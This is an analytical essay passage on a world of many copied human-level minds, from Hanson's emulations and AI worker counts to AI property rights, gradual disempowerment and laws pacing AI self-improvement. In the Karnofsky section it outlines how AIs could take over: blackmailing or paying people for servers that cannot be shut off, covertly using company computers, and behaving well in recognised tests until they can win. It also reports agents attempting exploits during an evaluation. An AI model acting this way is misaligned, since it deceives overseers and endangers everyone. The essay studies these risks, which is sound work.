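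The same problem affects voting. The largest clans can outvote humanity if every copy has a vote, but if each clan has only one, the minds that do nearly all the work have almost no say. Hanson thought this kind of exclusion led to rebellion. Hughes suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other representing bodies.

Hanson and Hughes came closer to agreement on enforcement. Hanson imagined that an upload's hardware costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An upload who needs 10,000 workers for a new business can hire them legally for $1 million a year, or secretly make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies won't complain to the authorities. To prevent this, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run uploads efficiently, in every country, which would require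 global governance. Hughes agreed, and thought that better technology could make such monitoring cheaper. Neither explained how people would keep control of such a powerful inspectorate, which would probably depend on uploads itself.

### Competition and the balance of power

Hughes closed by recommending Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* as a more careful response to Hanson. Bostrom describes two ways competition could ruin the future without a war. In one, people hand over more and more of their thinking to outside programs until little of each person is left. In the other, minds that give up everything except work outcompete those that still spend time on what gives life meaning. His remedy is a "singleton", a single power at the top that can restrain competition everywhere. It might be a world government, an AI or a moral code that everyone shares.

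In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) applied similar reasoning to property, comparing AIs with Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that lost most of their genes in a laboratory where only fast copying mattered. AIs that don't have to respect human life and property might likewise outcompete those that do, and then use human settlements as raw material. Sotala was writing about superintelligent AI, but competition could have the same effect on minds of ordinary ability.

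However, respect for property is a handicap only where theft is profitable. If other clans, banks and courts punish thieves, selection favours honest uploads, just as it favours those who repay their loans. Whether uploads would respect human property therefore depends on whether anyone remains willing and able to punish theft from humans.

In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that most people might become idle rentiers who barely live off their savings. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about that chapter, replied that people with some capital would do quite well unless they multiplied too fast or others stole their capital or manoeuvred it away from them. A commenter proposed giving each lineage one vote and a guaranteed income, however many copies it made. Others pointed out that inefficient lineages would have to defend their resources against more competitive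 ones, which might attack by force, hacking, persuasion or politics. Enforcing the scheme would again require a singleton, someone with overwhelming power.

Hanson's peace argument depends on power staying divided among many groups, which copying could make harder to sustain. Conquerors have often run short of trusted officials and soldiers and had to bargain with local elites, but Shulman's loyal copies would remove that limit. Small differences in growth rates also matter more when economies grow fast. If two factions start equal and one doubles its economy every 12 months and the other every 18, the first is four times as large after six years. Its rivals can copy its methods or form an alliance against it, as states often have, so a single winner is not inevitable. But even a lasting balance would protect people only if the competing powers left their property alone.

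### Outnumbered by minds no cleverer than people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, that human-level ability would be enough for AI systems to overthrow humanity. Many other accounts of an AI takeover involve a mind that outwits everyone. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems coordinate to attempt a takeover, and asks only whether they would succeed.

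His case starts from numbers. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level model already has the hardware to run a huge number of copies:

copies × running time = computation used in training ÷ computation needed per second of running

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

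Nobody has to train an emulation from scratch, so the first one could arrive when there was barely enough hardware to run it. But a trained AI model arrives together with the large computing cluster used to train it.

People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky thinks the AIs would first need computers that are safe from shutdown. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people to rent servers for them. They might use a company's own servers while appearing to do their normal work, or make a deal with a government. They could then use those computers to earn money, develop weapons and break into other systems. Most would behave well until they were strong enough to win, much as a discontented population avoids hopeless attacks on its government.

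Karnofsky thinks keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger. If people ran only a few AIs and left most of the world's computers for other uses (a situation Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks"), a single escaped AI could copy itself onto hacked or rented servers with little competition.

Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so none could dominate. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs share aims that differ from ours, because the outcome would then depend on the strength of all AIs compared with all humans. He expects warning signs, but thinks isolated incidents wouldn't make the world stop using AI. Such incidents already occur; Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on AI agents that attempted exploits on Epoch's website during an outside alignment evaluation.

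The argument is reasonable, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the AIs coordinate. Experiments have found no consistent loyalty among copies of today's models. Having many AIs may also matter less than the comparison with Google suggests, because somebody has to divide up the work and combine the results. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that this could limit what even millions of automated researchers achieve. A rebellion of human-level minds would also still need electricity, spare parts and new chips from an industry that people could disrupt.

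On the other hand, by the time the AIs are numerous, companies may have put them to work in banks, power companies, data centres and armies, and ordinary people in such positions have sometimes overthrown governments. If nearly all of the AIs had the same hostile aim, it would be reckless for humans to count on winning.

### Counting AI workers

Dwarkesh Patel's rough figure of a million white-collar workers per gigawatt, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, allows each one 1,000 watts. Combined with the 5 gigawatts or more that OpenAI and Anthropic should each have at the end of 2026, it gives:

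2 companies × 5 gigawatts × 1 million workers per gigawatt = 10 million workers

This is about 0.2 percent of the world's working-age population, far below Karnofsky's 5 to 10 percent. It also assumes that the companies use all their computing to run workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimated that OpenAI used about 44 percent of its computing for inference. At that rate, the total would be 4.4 million workers.

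The choice of method makes an even bigger difference. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, and then asked how many tokens equal a day of human work. The table compares its answers with the count above and with the result of dividing OpenAI's computing power by a brain's.

| What counts as one worker | Hardware | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 watts of power | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | 10 million |
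| 240,000 tokens a day, based on the speed of human thought | OpenAI, 2025 | 80 million |
| 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day, based on software tasks | OpenAI, 2025 | 2.4 to 24 million |
| 10^15 operations a second, one estimate for a human brain | OpenAI, 2025 | 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the two token methods to get an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that range is 750 times the bottom, so Dwarkesh Patel's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

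*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) makes a worldwide estimate by projecting how much high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, manufacturers would ship from 2025 through 2027, and how many agents the resulting chips could run. Epoch AI gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. Dwarkesh Patel's rule of thumb of a million workers per gigawatt gives a similar number, 80 million, if the world adds 30 gigawatts in 2026 and 50 in 2027, as Dylan Patel supposed.

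An agent can also run for all 168 hours of the week, so 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million people working 40-hour weeks, which reaches the range that worried Karnofsky. But an hour of an agent's time is not yet worth an hour of a professional's. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

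In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the number of agents the world's AI chips could run had more than quadrupled in a year. At that rate, 10 million workers would become 250 million, or 5 percent of the working-age population, in a little over two years. The count is therefore most useful as a warning that if models become able to do whole jobs, the hardware to run them in very large numbers will probably exist already or follow soon.

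### Which of Hanson's safeguards survive

Hanson's uploads owe money for their hardware, and their repayments make humans rich. A trained model has no such debt. Its developer pays for the computers, and the owners receive everything the model's work earns rather than just loan payments. While this arrangement lasts, it protects the owners' wealth better than debt would. But a model that owns nothing would lose nothing if property law collapsed, unlike an upload with savings.

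Ownership is also much more concentrated than Hanson wanted. He hoped that most people would hold a share of every kind of capital, but two companies may soon control most of the world's usable computing. Dwarkesh Patel worries that most of the world's "people", measured by the work they do, would then be inside those two companies. If their AIs had the wrong aims, so would most of the world's minds. Even if the AIs were obedient, the companies would have enormous influence. Dwarkesh Patel saw government control as the alternative, but Dylan Patel said he trusted neither the government nor the heads of the two companies.

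Trained AIs work among people, as Hanson recommended, but they are owned, which he warned against. His warning rests on the history of human slaves, who wanted freedom before anyone enslaved them, whereas an AI's aims come from its training. If developers can train an AI not to seek independence, owning it need not provoke resistance, and Hanson's warning doesn't apply. If training leaves it with other aims, it is in about the worst position Hanson described, with no property, legal standing or lawful way to pursue them.

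An AI model has no childhood friends, but it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people keep promises, respect property and condemn murder. It can probably predict better than most people what a decent person would do. The same writing contains frauds, coups and stories about machines that rebel. A model that can predict decent behavior won't necessarily behave decently, so the training data is a reason for hope but not a safeguard in itself.

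Testing may be a better safeguard. As with Shulman's ems, a developer can put a model through 10,000 staged temptations and learn something about every instance. But testing has a limit, because an AI like the one in Karnofsky's scenario, which would rebel only when it could win, would behave well in every test it recognised as a test and in every real situation where rebellion was hopeless.

Copying also removes a protection that human societies get from disagreement. Suppose 1,000 independent groups each have a 1 percent chance of turning against everyone else in a given year. About ten will turn, and the other 990 can stop them. If all 1,000 groups run the same model with the same flaw, there may be a 1 percent chance that nearly all of them turn at once.

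Hanson was not persuaded that AI makes the problem of control worse. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that research on agency, the problem of getting someone to act in another's interest, does not show that smarter agents are harder to manage. He added that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and he saw no clear reason why AI would do it more, or more suddenly. His point about intelligence is reasonable for AI capped at human-level ability, since such an agent is no smarter than agents people already employ. But unlike ordinary employees, these agents could be copies of each other and could outnumber the entire society that employs them.

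### Giving AIs something to lose

One response is to let AIs own property and make contracts, as Hanson's uploads do. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They assume human-level AIs whose goals conflict with ours, and argue that by default each side would do best to disable the other first, even though both would be better off at peace. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs have feelings.

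Suppose, for illustration, that humans and AIs each get 5 if they leave each other alone. If one side attacks first, it gets 6 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 2. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs a right not to suffer needless harm would change little, but that rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages would allow long-run trade with humans. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 6 to each side, and trade raises the value of peace from 5 to 8. A side that expects the other to keep the peace then has no reason to attack. The law already gives these rights to nonhuman entities such as companies.

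Trade doesn't remove the danger entirely. In the example, a side that expects an attack should still attack, because 2 is better than 0. The gains from trade must also stay large, because if they shrink from 3 to less than 1, attacking is again the better choice. They could easily shrink that much as machines become able to do everything people can do. People would then mainly have land, power stations and computers to offer, and an attacker could take those. The proposal is therefore most promising in the early years, when AIs would still need people for a lot of work.

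Karnofsky would welcome a compromise that respected AIs' rights, if they should have any, but he doubts that AIs able to defeat us would settle for one. Property rights would also give AIs a legal way to get money and servers that nobody can switch off, which is the hardest step for the rebels in his scenario. If 10 million AI workers each earned $100,000 a year and kept a tenth, they would have $100 billion a year to spend. This spending would at least be visible, and governments could tax or restrict it. In a 2025 article, *Illusions of AI Consciousness*, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino also warned that rights for AIs that want to preserve themselves could conflict with people's ability to shut them down.

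It is also unclear who would own the property. An instance that exists for ten minutes has little use for a bank account. The model as a whole could own it, represented by whichever instances are running, but this would deter rebellion only if each instance cared what happened to the model after its own session ended. This is less of a problem for Hanson's uploads, because a person who lives for years and repays a loan has an obvious interest in keeping what is left.

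### Losing influence without a revolt

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power even if every AI obeyed its owner. They point out that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, vote, fight and create. When AI can do these things more cheaply, that dependence disappears, along with much of the pressure to take people's interests into account.

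Humans might lose power if governments no longer depended on them. A state that relies on taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and reasonably content, and a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers willing to do it. If the state can tax a few AI companies and use machines as police, it can ignore its citizens. Governments funded by oil rather than taxes on their people have often been less responsive to the public. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

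Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losing influence in one area causes people to lose it in others. Companies that earn most of the money can pay for lobbying and media, which shape laws and opinions, and new laws can then favour those companies. At each step, someone has a good reason to replace a person with an AI, because the AI is cheaper or a competitor has already made the switch. A country that refused to replace people might fall behind.

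Small first steps are already visible. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed Americans, published in August 2026, one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. Someone who delegates a task to AI keeps control of it, but the coworker has one less reason to expect a job. Dylan Patel described a larger step on the podcast. If an AI company can earn more by using its computing for its own research than by renting it out, it has little reason to sell to outsiders. Customers who depended on the best models would then lose access to them without anyone breaking a law.

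Bryan Caplan's comparison with shareholders suggests that humans could keep control through ownership. Shareholders control a company they don't work for because they can vote out its directors and go to court. These powers depend on judges, officials and police to enforce them. Humans who owned most of the world's capital but did none of the work would rely on AIs to manage their companies, report on the managers' performance, and carry out court orders if something went wrong.

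People still have a good deal of influence. Dylan Patel expected elected officials to restrict the release of new models and their use inside AI companies, because voters dislike AI. Voter pressure works while governments need voters' taxes, labour and cooperation. Laws that spread ownership or keep people in charge of courts and armed forces would therefore be much easier to pass before AI replaces most workers.

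## How long a world of merely human-level minds could last

The time people have to pass such laws depends partly on how long AI stays near human ability. The emulation models hold ability fixed. This is reasonable for emulations, because engineers would copy a brain without learning how it works, so they would find it hard to improve.

An em's makers would know how a synapse responds to a signal, but not what makes one person a better lawyer than another. In 1994 Hanson expected people's minds to stay much the same, with familiar motives and abilities, however many external computer aids they added. He noted that evolution had built the brain in a similar way, mostly leaving old systems alone and adding new ones around them.

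Extra hardware can run the lawyer faster or run more copies of her, but it doesn't remove this ignorance, so each copy is only as good a lawyer as she was.

### Hanson's estimate of a year or two

Hanson told Horgan that the age of em ends when the economy changes again. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, he projects from past economies that it will last a year or two of calendar time. He said in a talk about the book that the economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming lasted roughly 10,000 years, or ten doublings, before industry, which has brought perhaps 15 doublings so far. If the em economy doubled every month, a year or two would bring 12 to 24 doublings, about as many as in each of the last two eras.

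The calendar estimate is therefore only as reliable as the forecast of monthly doubling. At the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's 1998 model, 12 to 24 doublings would take 18 to 36 years, long enough for several elections and a new generation of biological humans.

A typical em would run at a thousand times human speed, so it would experience a year or two as one or two thousand years. Ems could therefore have a long history in a period that humans would barely have time to react to. Hanson thinks an em's useful career might last a subjective century, or about five weeks of calendar time.

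Hanson doesn't claim to know what would end the em era. He told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that something else may happen afterwards, "I know not what". In the Overcoming Bias post *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, he looks for a clue in earlier transitions. People had language and reasoning before they farmed, mathematics and writing before they industrialised, and they would have digital computers before ems. None of these innovations in calculation and communication changed the growth rate when it appeared, but each seems to have made the next era possible. Hanson takes this as a weak sign that another pair of such innovations might appear and spread during the middle of the em era, though three cases are too few to say much more.

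The assumption of fixed ability would fail most directly if researchers learned to redesign minds or to merge the skills of many copies into one mind, or if programmers wrote better AI from scratch. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson treated merging skills as difficult. As for writing AI from scratch, he calculated on Overcoming Bias that at past rates of progress, a typical subfield of AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level. At its present growth rate, the economy would double about 20 times in three centuries. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and these would take ten months if the economy doubled monthly. Hanson thinks ten doublings are still enough for an era worth studying.

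### Why emulation might be only a stage

Anna Salamon argued that emulation "is not a stable state" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. If human researchers can design artificial general intelligence, emulated researchers can design it faster. The period of merely human-level minds then ends when they build it, unless something permanently stops the research.

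This argument is hard to rebut because it doesn't require anyone to understand or improve the emulations themselves. It also fits Hanson's own figures. Ten months is very short for a biological human, but a fast em would experience it as more than 800 years, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from whether one measures time as humans or as ems experience it.

Salamon also expected emulations to change. Evolution improved the brain by trying variations, despite its untidy design, and researchers could do the same with emulations. Once they found a version that worked, they could copy it onto every available computer. Shulman's proposal to experiment on thousands or millions of copies is a way to find such versions without a theory of the brain.

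Suppose a clan tests 100,000 altered copies for a subjective month, keeps the best, and gains 1 percent in productivity each time. After 70 rounds, its productivity has doubled. If hardware for one em at human speed costs $10,000 a year, the whole programme costs about $6 billion. It takes almost six years at human speed, but about two days at a thousand times human speed. The total cost is the same at either speed if hardware cost is proportional to speed.

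Nobody knows whether that many improvements exist, or whether they would keep adding up. Shulman expected most changes to the emulation software to do harm. The experiments would also have to wait until hardware was far cheaper than it is now.

Once clans could afford such experiments, they would find it hard to refrain from them. Shulman argues that when pay barely covers the cost of hardware, any real gain in productivity lets a clan expand enormously, while a clan that falls behind can no longer cover its costs. Clans would therefore adopt changes that raised output even at some risk of insanity or altered values. He warns that over time this could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless.

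Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), on *The Age of Em*, makes a similar argument. Hanson's book allows for small "tweaks" to em minds, but Alexander thinks the changes would go much further. Researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of copies and reload any that died. Employers could give workers the mental effects of a stimulant without harming a body, or control the reward centres of their brains. Alexander expects the resulting ems to be "effectively inhuman" and incapable of falling in love. He thinks Hanson kept them human because people make better stories.

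Most of these tweaks would change what ems want more than what they can do. A stimulant, for example, might keep a lawyer at her best all day without raising her peak ability. Alexander's objection is therefore a serious problem for Hanson's predictions about em romance and leisure, but a much smaller one for his results on wages and growth. Shulman's experiments could push ems past the human-level cap, because they select for ability.

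Alexander also disputed Hanson's view that other AI was centuries away. Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their own fields had come toward human ability in 20 years, and they had said 5 to 10 percent of the way. Alexander objected that Hanson preferred these conversations to published surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within 50 years, and that he had not asked neuroscientists the same question about emulation. He added that engineers tend to build new machines before they understand the relevant biology, as with cars, which have combustion engines rather than artificial muscles, and that attempts to emulate a worm with only a few neurons had mostly failed.

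In his Overcoming Bias post on the review, Hanson replied that Alexander had accepted nearly everything on the book's main subject, what would happen if cheap ems were the next great social change. He treated the likelihood of that scenario as a side topic on which he claimed less expertise. This is a fair defence of a conditional forecast, but the length of the em era depends heavily on how far away other AI is, and events have supported Alexander's view on that question.

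A short-lived stage could still be useful. Salamon pointed out that the United States built an atomic bomb about four years before any other country. If a country with a similar lead ran emulations at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on making AI safe. Computers would seem a thousand times slower to these researchers, which Salamon saw as an advantage because they could more easily keep up with the AI programs they were testing. But slower computers would also limit how many experiments they could run, so they would gain far more time for thinking than for testing.

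### Models that developers keep retraining

Developers don't fully understand trained models either, but they can make better ones by running the training procedure again with more computing power, better data or a better algorithm. There is no such procedure for making a better brain, so raising an emulation's ability above human level would require understanding how the brain works.

Trained models also help to build their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If this trend continues far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

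The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's guess that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

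The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also reports, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take much on trust.

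If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms require both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing stays the same, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour.

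Cotra's own estimate is a speed-up of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. These numbers are rough, but at such speed-ups ordinary people with AI assistants are close to Hanson's fast minds.

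The acceleration surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is harder to see from public models alone, because Anthropic keeps its strongest models internal.

### No single human level

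On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been unproven since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI does much less well on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best score in November 2026 was 41.3 percent, reported by Anthropic for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That was up from a best of 2.5 percent in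 October 2025, but the model still fell short on most projects.

AI in 2026 is better than the best humans at some work and worse than ordinary professionals at other work. A single average level would hide this difference, which matters most to an employer.

In Hanson's growth model, the equation L = H + U counts one machine worker as equal to one human worker. To see how a worker with uneven abilities differs, suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs $100. If the AI fails, the client still has to pay the freelancer to do the project.

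| How often the AI succeeds | Average cost of a project |
|---|---|
| No AI | $1,000 |
| 2.5% | $1,095 |
| 21% | $910 |
| 41.3% | $707 |
| 90% | $220 |
| Always, so nobody has to check | $20 |

At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the AI isn't worth trying. Even a rate of 41.3 percent lowers the cost by less than a third, although an attempt costs a fiftieth of the freelancer's price. A million more copies of the agent wouldn't help, because people would still have to check their work and redo the failures. The AI starts to replace people one for one only near the bottom of the table, where most of the fall in cost also occurs. Hanson's version with a range of jobs suits present AI better, because it lets machines take over work gradually.

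Software development has the same problem. One example, from a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, is engineers who used to spend half their time on work other than writing code. If each piece of code still needs the same amount of that other work, and AI can't speed it up, their output could only double even if writing code took no time. Anthropic's eightfold increase therefore means either that AI has also taken over much of the other work or that much of the extra code adds little.

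Unevenness also affects measurements of progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear criteria for success, so they resemble the work that AI does best. The measurements also become unreliable for tasks that would take a person more than 16 hours. Even if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles on such tests, progress on the freelance projects may be much slower.

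Copying a brain copies everything the person can do, so an em matches that person in every skill at once. Trained AI reaches human level in different skills at different times. By the time a model can do every freelance project, it will probably be even further ahead of people in mathematics than it is now. Trained AI is therefore unlikely ever to match people in every skill without surpassing them in any, unless somebody deliberately brings that about.

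### What could hold ability in place

Ability might stop rising on its own if there were a natural ceiling near the level of the best humans. A model that only imitated people might level off there. But developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a model can keep improving at these even when humans have nothing left to teach it. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against a human ceiling in mathematics. Work that takes years to judge, such as running a company, gives a model much slower feedback, so a ceiling could last longer there. More generally, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

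Scarce computing is a more likely obstacle, since researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing is fixed, but only twice as much if computing also doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, rather than 80 percent. He concludes that rules limiting computing for research look more attractive.

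However, a scarcity of computing power alone only slows progress. It could hold ability near a fixed level only if the leading developers' computing power stopped growing. Even then, better algorithms could get more out of the same chips.

The remaining way to prolong such a world is by law. Because there is no single human level, a law could hardly forbid AI that is "better than people" and would have to restrict something easier to measure, such as computing or time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that work on safety could keep up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that would, among other things, slow self-improvement by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help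 build later ones.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). It also postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, and used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said the 14-day wait might become longer.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the LessWrong user annawang (2026) describes how such a law might work. A developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version only for safety testing, but could keep training it. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and the new one could stop it. A stricter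 law could also block further training, but that would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

One objection is that the wait would gain little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the effect of a wait in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped pacing might gain a year or two. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The AI Futures Project has discussed a stronger rule that would allow only AI trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

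In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that the safe course is to stop rather than slow down. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the figure of 14 days, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. If six more generations of models separated us from a dangerous one, as Häggström supposes, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

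Others distrust the source of the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Dave Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning. An equal limit on all companies would tend to preserve that lead. This is a good reason to have a government set and enforce the rule, but it doesn't show that waiting is a bad idea.

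Open-weight models also weaken a wait that only some developers observe. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, then by the end of a 90-day wait anyone could download a model nearly as good as the one the developer had held back. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His proposal would slow each step, but it sets no level of ability at which development would stop.
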